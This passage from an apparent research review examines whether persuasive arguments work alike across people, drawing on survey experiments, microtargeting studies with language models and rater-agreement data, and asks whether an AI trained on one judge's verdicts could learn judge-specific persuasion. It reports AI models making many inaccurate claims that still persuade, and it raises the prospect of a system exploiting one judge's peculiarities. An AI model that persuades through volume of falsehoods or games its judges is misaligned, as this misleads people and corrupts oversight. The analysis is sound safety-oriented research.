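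One of the book's examples is an opinion article in which Senator Rand Paul proposed a flat tax, meaning a single income tax rate for nearly everyone. Coppock and two collaborators studied 860 people recruited online and 518 policy professionals, such as journalists and congressional staff, and showed the article to some people in each group. Respondents then rated the proposal from 1 to 7. Among the people recruited online, the article raised Republicans' support by 1.13 points and Democrats' by 0.54. Among the professionals, the increases were 0.52 and 0.29. Ten days later, 80% of the change remained among the online Republicans, 58% among the online Democrats, and less than half among the professionals.

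All four groups moved towards the flat tax, which is evidence against backlash. But the online Republicans moved twice as far as the online Democrats, and if the true effects had been equal, a gap that large would have arisen by chance only about 2% of the time. Coppock considers the two effects qualitatively similar. The article moved people in both parties even though Coppock says it lacks strong evidence for its claims, so an argument's success across groups is weak evidence of its quality.

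The book draws on 23 experiments, some new and some repeated or re-analysed, on subjects that include gun control, the minimum wage, free trade and drone strikes. A typical message changed opinions by about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, and a third to a half of the effect remained after ten days. None of the experiments found backlash. Coppock's earlier dissertation (2016), which covered 20 experiments, also found none in groups defined by demographics, prior attitudes or combinations of the two. Other researchers have reported backlash, and Coppock accepts that it has probably occurred but considers it far from the norm.

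More recent work on climate change supports the same conclusion. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans and found that six had significant effects. According to the Stanford Woods Institute's *How to talk about climate change across political divides*, several of the messages reliably influenced both Democrats and Republicans, though even the strongest shifted beliefs by only a few percentage points.

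Coppock's claim covers facts and arguments but not group cues, which tell people where their party or another group stands. News that Republicans in Congress support a bill, for example, usually makes Republican voters like it more and Democratic voters like it less. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* tested whether such cues also make people less responsive to arguments. It used 48 messages on 24 issues and told some respondents that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leaders' positions often moved people more than the arguments did, but they didn't weaken the response to the arguments, and the two effects seemed to add together.

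Five political scientists discussed the book's limits in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023). John Sides and Eunji Kim doubted that much political persuasion comes without group cues. Sides also asked whether the thesis still holds if one party moves two or three times as far as the other, as happened with the flat tax. Jamie Druckman pointed out that, according to established theories of persuasion, people differ in their ability and motivation to think about a message, and that the book doesn't examine either. The 2020 advertising experiments likewise didn't measure personality, moral values, interest in politics or how much people enjoy thinking, because Coppock and colleagues kept each survey short so they could afford more of them.

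*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested some characteristics of this kind in an experiment on how far AI models move people towards the side the model takes. The characteristics were people's trust in language models, their familiarity with them, how neutral they thought the models were, their interest in politics and the range of news they followed. After correction for the number of tests, none of the five made a significant difference to the effect. But the main sample had only 1,523 people. By the formula above, a sample of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal halves only if the difference is at least about 0.29 standard deviations, nearly three times the whole effect that Coppock considers typical. People with different levels of trust could therefore have responded quite differently without producing a significant result.

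Coppock also argues that backlash theorists confuse being persuaded by an argument with liking it, since people can resent a message and still move towards its position. This complicates the comparison with an AI system's human judge, who says which argument is better rather than reporting a change of attitude. A Democrat who reads Paul's article, moves half a point towards a flat tax and still opposes it may well decide that Paul lost the argument.

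### Do groups agree on which message is best?

Suppose one article moves Republicans by 5 points and Democrats by 4, while another moves Republicans by 4 and Democrats by 5. Both articles fit parallel persuasion, since both parties move in the same direction by similar amounts. But the more persuasive article for Republicans is the less persuasive one for Democrats. This is called rank heterogeneity, and Dev's responses illustrated it in the earlier example. It matters little here, since either party would move only one point less if shown its less persuasive article.

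We can compare how groups rank messages only if the messages differ enough to rank. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed every experiment that campaigns ran on Swayable, a commercial testing platform, during the 2018 and 2020 American elections. In the 146 experiments, more than 500,000 people saw 617 advertisements from 51 campaigns, all Democratic or otherwise left-leaning. Because the researchers had the complete archive, nobody could have left out disappointing results.

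The first two columns of figures below give their estimates of the average effect on voting intentions and of how much the true effects vary. The third applies the best-of-ten calculation from the theory section, assuming that the effects follow a bell curve and the campaign knows which advertisement is best. The last is a rough calculation of how many people would have to see each of two typical advertisements for researchers to have an 80% chance of telling their effects apart. "Lower offices" means races other than the presidency, such as those for Congress.

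| Election | Average effect (points) | Standard deviation (points) | Best of ten (points) | People needed per advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, lower offices | 2.3 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 14,000 |
| 2020, lower offices | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 120,000 |
| 2020, president | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 340,000 |

So messages do differ in persuasiveness. In the 2018 races, the best of ten advertisements would be twice as persuasive as the average one. Adjusting for respondents' prior opinions can considerably reduce the numbers in the last column, but the archive has only about 800 respondents per advertisement. That is enough to estimate how much advertisements vary overall, but far too few to rank the typical advertisements of 2020, even before dividing the respondents into groups.

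Hewitt and colleagues still conclude that campaigns should test their advertisements. In their simulations, a campaign does best by spending more than 10% of its media budget on experiments. The people who take part in a test are not the voters who later see the winning advertisement, so this advice assumes that the results transfer to some extent from one group to the other. But it requires only that the average voter in the test resemble the average voter outside it.

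Campaigns have to run tests because nobody can reliably predict the results. Hewitt and colleagues coded each advertisement for its tone, messenger, emotional appeal, use of facts and other features that matter in theories of persuasion. These features explained very little of the variation in results, and those that predicted success in the 2018 races for lower offices failed to do so in 2020. In an earlier thesis, Hewitt (2022) tested theories about which messages suit which kinds of people and found their predictions unreliable, with mixed results across issues. This is stronger evidence against the theories than for everyone having the same favourites, because groups may still rank messages differently in ways the theories don't predict.

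The 2020 advertising experiments allow a crude estimate of how far the groups agree. As with two judges in the theory section, the correlation between two subgroups is roughly the variance of the advertisements' overall effects divided by the variance of their effects on subgroups. For the candidates' ratings, that is 0.07² / 0.15², or about 0.2, so an advertisement's success with one subgroup would be a poor guide to its success with another. For voting intentions, the two standard deviations are the same, so the correlation is about 1, and success with one subgroup would be an almost perfect guide. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the tests couldn't rule out that all the advertisements had the same overall effect. The experiments had 34,000 participants, enough to show that advertising effects are small but too few to show whether groups agree about which advertisements work best.

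Asking people to compare messages directly gives clearer results and more closely resembles a judge's task. In *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2022) showed people in the UK pairs of political arguments and asked which was more persuasive. They wrote 336 arguments, one for each combination of 12 policy issues, two sides and 14 types of rhetoric, such as appeals to authority, appeals to morality, comparisons with other countries and personal attacks.

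Appeals to authority did relatively well on average, while personal attacks and metaphors did badly. But arguments of the same type differed from each other much more than the types did on average. Some appeals to authority were among the weakest arguments, and comparisons with other countries were among both the best and the worst. A rule such as "cite an expert" would therefore be a poor guide to which argument wins.

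Blumenau and Lauderdale then ran a second experiment to test whether these verdicts were related to persuasion. They showed arguments to different respondents and measured their attitudes. The first group's verdicts strongly predicted how far and in which direction each argument moved the second group's attitudes. Of all the evidence from survey experiments, this comes closest to a direct test of transfer, because the people who were persuaded had no influence on the verdicts. It also partly addresses the concern that a verdict on an argument is different from a change of attitude, though the size of the effects varied greatly between issues.

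*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) collected 9,702 human annotations of AI-generated debate transcripts and used them to rank persuasiveness, both for all annotators together and for demographic subgroups. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the ranking from left-leaning annotators agreed with the overall ranking at 0.990. For annotators aged 70 and over, the figure was 0.776, but that ranking was based on only 174 annotations, so some of the disagreement may be noise.

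The overall ranking includes each subgroup's own annotations, which raises the agreement. Left-leaning annotators supplied 4,773 of the 9,702 annotations, nearly half, so their ranking would have correlated with the overall one at about 0.7 even if everyone else's had been unrelated to theirs. But a correlation of 0.99 still requires the two halves to correlate at roughly 0.96, so left-leaning annotators and everyone else evidently found nearly the same things persuasive.

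*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* also ranked the debates by a formal standard of logical argumentation, and this ranking agreed far less with the overall human ranking, at 0.410. The logical ranking doesn't measure truth, but the low agreement fits the possibility, raised in the theory section, that people's shared responses reflect a good deal besides an argument's soundness.

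### From groups to individuals

Groups can agree almost perfectly while their members hardly agree at all, because averaging cancels individual peculiarities, as it does for a panel. If the responses of any two people to a set of arguments have a correlation of r, and their peculiarities have nothing to do with which group they belong to, the averages of two groups of k people have a correlation of

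kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

| Correlation between two people | Groups of 10 | Groups of 100 | Groups of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Even if individuals' judgments correlated at only 0.1, the average judgments of two groups of 240 people would correlate at 0.96, the figure estimated for the debate annotators. Individuals may also have agreed only weakly in Blumenau and Lauderdale's second experiment, in which the pooled verdicts of many people predicted the average response of many others. Both results are encouraging for a system trained on thousands of raters, because the raters' peculiarities largely cancel, but they are much less informative about a system that has learned to persuade one person.

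In a 2019 draft of the book, Coppock's thesis was that "everyone" responds to information by about the same amount. By 2021 it was about "people from different groups". The experiments support the second version, which allows people within a group to differ. Suppose half the members of each party respond only to statistics and the other half only to personal stories, and each half moves 10 points when it reads the kind of article it responds to. An article full of statistics would then move both parties by 5 points on average, and so would an article full of stories. The parties would look identical, though an article that persuaded one reader would have no effect on half of the others.

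Averages can hide even more when the outcome is a yes or a no. The average effect is then the share of people the message wins over minus the share it puts off. An effect of 0.7 percentage points could mean that 0.7% of people moved towards the candidate and nobody moved away, or that 10.7% moved towards the candidate and 10% moved away. Coppock found no backlash in any group, which makes the second possibility less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the people put off by a message might be scattered across all the groups.

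*Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025), a re-analysis of the effects of televised election debates, deals with the problem by assuming that the debates dissuaded nobody. On that assumption, the average effect was at most 1.06% among people under 50 and at most 0.40% among older people. These averages include voters who were already persuaded and so could not be won over. Excluding them raises the overall limit to 3.37%, or to 7.91% after allowing for sampling error. The calculation requires the assumption, which rules out anyone who responds as Carla did.

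Researchers can look for individual differences without this assumption by checking whether a message makes people's answers more spread out. Suppose answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 in the control group, and the message's effect varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10. If the effect is unrelated to people's starting views, the answers of those who saw the message will have a standard deviation of 31.6. Detecting such a small increase takes about 2,800 people in each group. If the message has its largest effect on people who started furthest from its conclusion, the group's answers may end up closer together, which hides the individual differences completely.

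The messages used may also make people look more alike than they would in a system that trains on one judge's verdicts. Campaigns write advertisements for large audiences, so they have good reason to avoid material that appeals to only a few people. A debater rewarded by a single judge has no such reason, and it can try thousands of arguments where a campaign tries ten. Even if people respond only slightly differently to ordinary political messages, such a large search could find the unusual arguments to which one person responds differently from everyone else.

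To measure individual differences directly, researchers need each person to judge many arguments and many people to judge each argument. Most survey experiments show each respondent only one or two messages, because the first message can change what the respondent thinks and so affect their response to the second.

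## Tailoring experiments: does fitting the argument to the listener help?

Researchers can look for judge-specific persuasion without recording everyone's response to every argument. They can choose the argument they expect to suit a particular person and test whether it persuades more than the best general argument. If it does, part of its effect must come from the match. Political campaigns call such tailoring microtargeting when they base it on detailed personal data.

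When tailoring doesn't help, the result is harder to interpret than when it does. Everyone may prefer the same arguments, or the researchers may just have guessed badly which arguments would suit whom. Guessing well is hard because, as Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, people struggle to set aside their own reaction to an advertisement when they predict its effect on people unlike themselves.

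### What to compare a tailored argument with

Matching arguments to listeners can seem to help even when the same argument works best for all of them. Take Ana and Ben, two of the imaginary judges introduced earlier. Argument X moves Ana by 20 points and Ben by 6, while argument Y moves them by 10 and 3. Suppose a researcher mistakenly decides that Y is the right argument for people like Ben. Showing X to Ana and Y to Ben moves them by 11.5 points on average, compared with 8 if the arguments are swapped, so matching seems to work. But showing X to both would move them by 13. Dev does need a different argument from Ana, because X moves Dev by only 4 points and Y by 12.

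| Judges | Matched | Mismatched | Random choice | Best single argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 11.5 | 8 | 9.75 | 13 |
| Ana and Dev | 16 | 7 | 11.5 | 12 |

Matching beats both mismatching and a random choice in each row. But for Ana and Ben, matching does no better than the best single argument, which the other two comparisons don't show.

Some studies compare tailored messages with randomly chosen ones. In *Estimating the Micro-Targeting Effect*, an experiment on the 2020 US presidential election, 1,500 people each saw one of five advertisements at random. An algorithm learned from their responses, and another 900 people saw the advertisement it chose for them. Showing everyone the strongest of the five would also have beaten the random choice, so this comparison alone can't show whether tailoring helped.

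The model in the theory section gives an idea of how large the advantage of tailoring could be. With all variances equal to 1, the best of ten arguments for a particular judge moves that judge by 2.67, while the one a very large panel prefers moves that judge by 2.18 on average. Perfect tailoring would therefore add 22%, and more if people's responses were less alike.

### Advertisements matched to personality

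Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, matched Facebook advertisements to people's personalities. Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected them by their Likes, the pages and topics they had endorsed. People who liked the science fiction series *Stargate*, for example, tended to be introverted.

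In the first experiment, a beauty retailer's advertisements reached 3.1 million users. Some suited introverts and others suited extraverts, and both audiences received both kinds. The second experiment promoted a crossword app to 84,000 people who were high or low in openness to experience, a preference for novelty over convention. The table gives the share of each audience that bought something or installed the app.

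| Audience | Advertisement for this audience | Advertisement for the opposite audience |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts (purchases per 100,000) | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts (purchases per 100,000) | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Low openness (installs per 1,000) | 9.6 | 4.1 |
| High openness (installs per 1,000) | 4.8 | 5.4 |

People who saw a matching advertisement were 1.54 times as likely to buy from the beauty retailer, and 1.31 times as likely to install the crossword app, as people who saw a mismatched one. Matching gains much less when compared with showing everyone the better of the two advertisements. For the beauty retailer, the introverts' advertisement did better overall, and matching beats it by about 11%. That gain comes entirely from extraverts buying more often when shown their own advertisement, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if they had no real preference.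 For the crossword app, matching gains nothing, because the low-openness advertisement did at least as well as the other with both audiences, which resemble Ana and Ben.

A third experiment promoted a puzzle game to an introverted audience, and a message written for introverts produced about 15% more installs than the company's usual one. Because the experiment had only one audience, the message might have worked better because it appeals more to everybody, though Matz and colleagues give separate evidence that general appeal doesn't explain the whole effect.

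Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook's own software might have produced the results. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that an advertiser chooses an audience, but the platform decides which members see each advertisement, looking for a suitable mix of users for each one. If the introverts' advertisement went mainly to introverts who shop online a lot, it would sell more even if personality made no difference.

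In their *Reply to Eckles et al*, the researchers agreed that such software can threaten field experiments in general but thought it highly unlikely to explain their pattern of results. The original analysis gave the same answer after controlling for age, but a platform knows much more about its users than their age. Only random assignment would have removed the problem.

### Choosing the best advertisement for each voter

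Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem and used the harder comparison in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. MIT News describes the method in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people saw either basic information about a policy, which was an immigration bill or a universal basic income, or one of many video advertisements for it. The researchers used the responses to train a model that predicted which advertisement would work best on whom. In the second phase, more than 5,000 other people saw the basic information, a random advertisement, the advertisement that had done best overall, or the one the model picked for them using between one and four of their characteristics.

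Targeting advertisements by a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best general advertisement. Adding more characteristics did not increase the benefit. The gain differed substantially between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a less common kind of campaign.

A 70% advantage is about three times what perfect tailoring achieves in the theory section's model. The model would produce such an advantage only if the correlation between two people's responses were at most about 0.35, instead of 0.67. Unless the estimate is much too high, some groups of voters responded best to clearly different advertisements, at least on one issue. The 2016 campaign experiments were too small to settle that.

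Using further characteristics brought no benefit, perhaps because voters differ mainly in one respect, such as party. But 23,000 people, divided among many advertisements, may also have been too few for the model to learn finer differences.

In *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025) tried to tailor climate messages to individuals. They first asked each person in a representative British sample to choose between two messages, four times. The messages had interchangeable parts, including an emotional opening, a promised benefit such as jobs, and policies for areas such as transport and housing. They combined the most popular parts into one general message. They also used the choices to train a model that predicted which parts each person in a new sample would like.

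The general message raised support for net-zero policies from 42% to 52%. The individually tailored messages did better only among people who already favoured climate action. The model could predict individual reactions to some extent, because messages it predicted people would dislike reduced their support, and this drop was larger than the increase from messages it predicted they would like. But the parts of the message that varied included the policies themselves, so someone who disliked a message may have been objecting to a tax, whereas a debater's possible arguments all support the same answer.

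### Messages written by AI

Both of those teams chose from ready-made material, but a language model can write a new message for each reader. Matz, Teeny and colleagues used ChatGPT to fit messages to readers' psychological profiles in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024). Across four studies with 1,788 people, these messages influenced readers more than messages without personalisation did.

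Research on AI-written political advertisements has found smaller effects. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, people rated advertisements on a five-point scale. The paper estimates that an advertisement fitted to readers' personalities, instead of one with a typical mismatch, would push an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000 past the middle of the scale. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* that matched advertisements still received higher ratings when a pop-up warned readers about the targeting.

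Both of these studies relied on ratings, which may not match changes of mind. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites conversations about charity in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently affect their donations. An effect on ratings alone would still matter for a system that trains on them.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, measured changes in attitudes and included both comparisons. GPT-4 wrote each participant a message of about 200 words on one of four issues. Some messages used between one and nine of the participant's real characteristics, some used false ones, and some used no personal data. The table shows the effect of each kind on support for the message's position, in percentage points.

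| Issue | Real characteristics | False characteristics | No personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

On NATO, a correctly tailored message was almost six times as effective as a wrongly tailored one, but a third less effective than the general message. The general message also did significantly better than the correctly tailored one on China. Averaged over all four issues, the gap between the general and correctly tailored messages could be due to chance. Tailoring to each additional characteristic added only 0.13 points, which could also be due to chance.

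Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best argument for a policy may depend little on who is reading it. GPT-4 may not accurately predict what particular groups believe. Or it may predict only a group's most common opinion and write to a stereotype that puts off many of the group's members. Only the first explanation would mean that good arguments carry over from one reader to another.

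*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) observes that personalisation gives a persuader strictly more options, since one who knows the reader can still send the general message. Ideal tailoring would therefore never do worse than a general message. GPT-4's tailored messages did worse on China and NATO, so it must have tailored them badly, and their failure is only weak evidence that readers are all alike.

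### Conversations with and without personal data

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* compared a single generic AI message with messages customised to the recipient and with interactive conversations, in which the persuader could adapt. Nearly all of them changed attitudes, by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but neither customisation nor interaction was demonstrably better than the generic message.

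In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated in writing for about ten minutes, some against GPT-4 and some against each other. Each person argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and rated their own agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Half of the opponents, human and AI, were told the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

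With this information, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds of bringing people closer to its view than a human opponent who lacked the information. Without it, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Human opponents who received the information did no better than those who didn't.

Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 had a significant advantage with personal data over GPT-4 without it, but they had made a calculation error. Their *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) puts the odds 48.7% higher with personal data, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The data could therefore have made no difference or more than doubled the odds. The comparison used only 300 debates, enough to detect an effect of about a third of a standard deviation but not one much smaller.

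Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a far larger test. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults took part, most of them talking with one of 19 language models about a political issue. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways:

- **Prompts.** The model saw the person's initial opinion and the reasons they had given for it.
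- **Further training.** The researchers trained models on successful conversations, about half of which came with the person's opinion, reasons and nine other details, such as age, ideology and trust in AI.
- **Selection.** At every turn, a reward model used the same information to choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 point. An average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for about a twentieth of the effect. Other changes did much more:

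| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instructing the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Selecting replies with a reward model (openly available models) | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

In the experiment, telling the model to appeal to the listener's own moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

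The more successful changes mostly came with more factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so the effect of personalisation was equivalent to between one and two extra claims. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 claims in a conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. But only 62% of those claims were accurate, down from 78%.

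When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to invent facts, it became less accurate but no more persuasive, so the errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. People apparently responded to the amount of information and didn't notice that its quality had declined. If so, judges share this weakness.

### Why personal data help so little

The 0.43 points measure only the benefit of giving the model personal data. A model without that data can still fit its argument to the listener by responding to their objections. In the same experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. That advantage may come partly from adapting to the listener and partly from saying more.

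Personal data may also predict very little about which arguments a person prefers. In the theory section's model, suppose that someone tailoring arguments can predict some share of the variance in x, the response particular to one listener, and uses that prediction to pick the best of ten arguments.

| Share of x that the tailor can predict | Effect on the listener | Advantage over the best general argument |
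|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 0% |
| 5% | 2.20 | 1% |
| 10% | 2.23 | 2% |
| 50% | 2.43 | 12% |
| All | 2.67 | 22% |

Individual peculiarities account for a third of the variance in people's responses here, but someone who can predict only a tenth of them gains almost nothing by tailoring arguments. So individuals can differ greatly even when knowing their age and education brings little or no detectable benefit.

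It also matters how the tailor learns what works on an audience. Tappin's team measured which advertisements worked on which voters, while GPT-4 had to rely on what it had already learned about groups such as Democrats or older people. This may be why tailoring helped in the first case and not in the second. The study by Sorace and colleagues is a partial exception, since their model learned from real choices and its tailored messages still did worse than the general one. But it was predicting the tastes of individuals, which is harder than predicting those of a party.

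### Experiments with newer models

Hackenburg and Margetts thought that later models might tailor more effectively than GPT-4, but the 2026 experiments don't clearly show that the advantage of tailoring has grown. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for donations and found that personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in one of its two studies. In that study, people wrote messages for their own demographic group, whereas in the other they had to write for several groups. Messages tailored to the wrong group did worst in both studies.

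Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, moved people's attitudes 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it, even though its conversations lasted as many turns as before. This suggests that most of the AI's advantage comes from the volume of information it provides.

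The advantage also held for most kinds of listener. The researchers divided people by 14 characteristics into 49 overlapping groups, and the AI did significantly better than humans in 45 of them. Only people's initial opinion and their knowledge of the issue clearly changed the size of its lead. The lead was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable people and 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones. Like the gap between Ana and Ben, these differences in amount are not evidence of judge-specific persuasion.

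Some newer systems analyze the audience in more detail. *ARGUS* (Hu, 2026) describes one that lists the audience's likely beliefs, values and objections before it plans an argument. It won between 58% and 89% of its comparisons with simpler methods, but GPT-5.4 was the judge, so the results don't directly show whether people would find its arguments more convincing. The system also searched the web and revised its drafts, which may account for some of the wins.

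Only a small part of the research tests tailoring directly. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), most studies of AI persuasion use the same message for everyone.

### Learning one person's reactions

Nearly all these experiments tailor arguments to something the persuader knows in advance, such as a person's age, party or stated opinion. The persuader assumes the person will respond as similar people have. Even the reward model that selected replies for individual listeners was trained on other people's conversations.

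A persuader could instead try many arguments on one person and track what works. David Rand, one of the researchers on Tappin's team, told MIT News that this is easier in commerce than in politics. Facebook can find out whether someone bought a product and keep improving the ads it chooses, but a campaign rarely learns what its ad did to a voter. Like Facebook, an AI system that trains on a judge's verdicts can see what worked, because it gets a result after every case.

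Few studies test this kind of learning. *Sensed but Not Told* comes closer than most. Its AI adapts to a listener's bodily signals during a conversation, but it can use information from only that conversation.

An invented example suggests how much repetition could matter. Suppose a judge's particular liking for each type of argument has a standard deviation of 1, and mood, topic and other accidents add noise with a standard deviation of 3 to each verdict. After k verdicts on a type of argument, a system can predict a share k / (k + 9) of the variance in the judge's liking for it, which is 10% after one verdict, 50% after nine and 92% after a hundred. By the table above, the system's advantage over the best general argument would grow from about 2% after one verdict on each type to 12% after nine. Participants in these experiments usually had one or two conversations, but a judge who helps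 train an AI system may decide hundreds of cases.

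## Records of agreement: raters, debate panels and court juries on the same case

Tailoring experiments test for differences between listeners indirectly, by checking whether a persuader can exploit those differences. A more direct method is to give several people the same argument or case and compare their verdicts. Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of such verdicts, mostly to train software that predicts which arguments people find convincing. Courts also produce them when twelve jurors hear the same trial.

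### Agreement by chance

Suppose two judges decide the same 100 debates and agree on the winner in 82. If each judge picks the first speaker half the time, they would agree in about 50 debates by chance, so 82 is well above chance. But if each picks the first speaker in 90 debates, they would agree in about 82 even if neither had listened, because both would pick the first speaker in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of debates and the second in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

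Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The statistic κ is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. The first pair of judges has a κ of (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64, and the second pair has a κ of 0.

Kappa still depends on the cases. The same two judges will have a higher kappa on a set of lopsided debates, with some easy wins for each side, than on a set of close ones.

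### Pairs of arguments for the same side

For *Which argument is more convincing?* (2016), Habernal and Gurevych took 1,052 short arguments from two debating websites and paired those on the same side of a question, such as whether schools should require physical education. Five online workers judged each of the 16,927 pairs, choosing the more convincing argument or calling the two equal, and gave a reason. The researchers instructed them to be objective and not to judge whether the claim was true.

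To train their software, Habernal and Gurevych needed one "correct" label for each pair. They used a program that estimates how reliable each worker is and gives reliable workers more weight, and they dropped the 5% of pairs with the least certain labels. For a stricter dataset, they also dropped ties and any pair that completed a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. That left 11,650 pairs, or 69% of the original pairs. Simpson and Gurevych later used this dataset in *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* (2018) and treated it as noise-free because the cleaning had removed disagreements.

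Workers still disagreed about many of the pairs that remained after the cleaning removed conflicts between labels. Each label in the strict dataset is based on five votes, and by Habernal and Gurevych's counts, about 24% of those votes don't match the label. In the fuller dataset, which includes ties, an average of 3.5 votes in five match. This overstates the agreement, because the label comes from the same votes. If workers had voted at random, using the three answers about as often as they did in practice, the most popular answer would still have received about 2.9 votes in five. Their agreement was therefore only about 30% of the way from random voting to unanimity.

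Habernal and Gurevych put human performance at 93.5%, but that figure comes from a pilot study and is based on the best-ranked worker on each pair, whose vote had also helped determine the label.

The labels fit a single ranking fairly well. In an average topic, only 35 of about 400 untied pairs contradicted the order implied by the others. Different groups of workers judged different pairs, so a crowd with no common taste would have produced far more contradictions. Individual workers could still have disagreed a good deal. If three workers in every five rank the arguments A, B, C and the other two rank them C, B, A, the majority's order is consistent even though two in five disagree with every label.

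Raters can also agree in preferring a poorly supported argument. In one pair, an argument for compulsory physical education included the claim that 112,000 people had died from lack of exercise so far in 2011. Four of the five workers preferred it to its rival, and one praised its use of statistics. Only the fifth objected that neither argument cited evidence.

### Arguments for opposite sides

Workers who compare two arguments for the same conclusion can largely ignore their own opinion of it, but a debate judge usually has to compare arguments for opposite conclusions.

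Calvin Deans-Browne, Henrik Singmann and their collaborators measured how much judges' own opinions affect their ratings of arguments. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (2025), 112 Americans rated political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, from 1 (extremely false) to 7 (extremely true). They then rated the quality of 75-word arguments for those claims from 1 to 6. Some arguments were good, while others included evidence that undermined their conclusion.

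People rated the good arguments 0.68 points higher than the inconsistent ones. Each extra point of belief in the claim raised the rating by 0.20, so someone who fully believed a claim rated an argument for it 1.2 points higher than someone who fully disbelieved it. Deans-Browne and Singmann also ran three experiments for a paper in *Cognition*. In the first, belief had about three times the effect of quality, as Hedrih (2025) reports in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. Such ratios compare the gap between believers and disbelievers with the gap between the particular good and bad arguments used, so worse bad arguments would make the ratios smaller.

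In the 2025 experiment, believers and disbelievers preferred the good arguments by about the same amount, although a sample of 112 could have missed a modest difference. People with opposing views could therefore agree about which argument for a claim is best while disagreeing about which side has the better case.

Suppose one side in a debate offers a good argument and the other an inconsistent one. By these estimates, an undecided judge would rate the good argument 0.68 points higher, and a firm supporter of its conclusion would rate it 1.88 points higher. A firm opponent would rate it 0.52 points lower, because the 1.2 points from belief outweigh the 0.68 from quality. The opponent would then pick the worse argument, even though all three judges give quality the same weight.

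In one of the experiments in *Cognition*, according to Hedrih, the inconsistent arguments for the left-wing and right-wing conclusions used essentially the same sentences in a different order. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each gave higher ratings to the version that supported their own side. In Britain, *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 840 adults who rated arguments about immigration.

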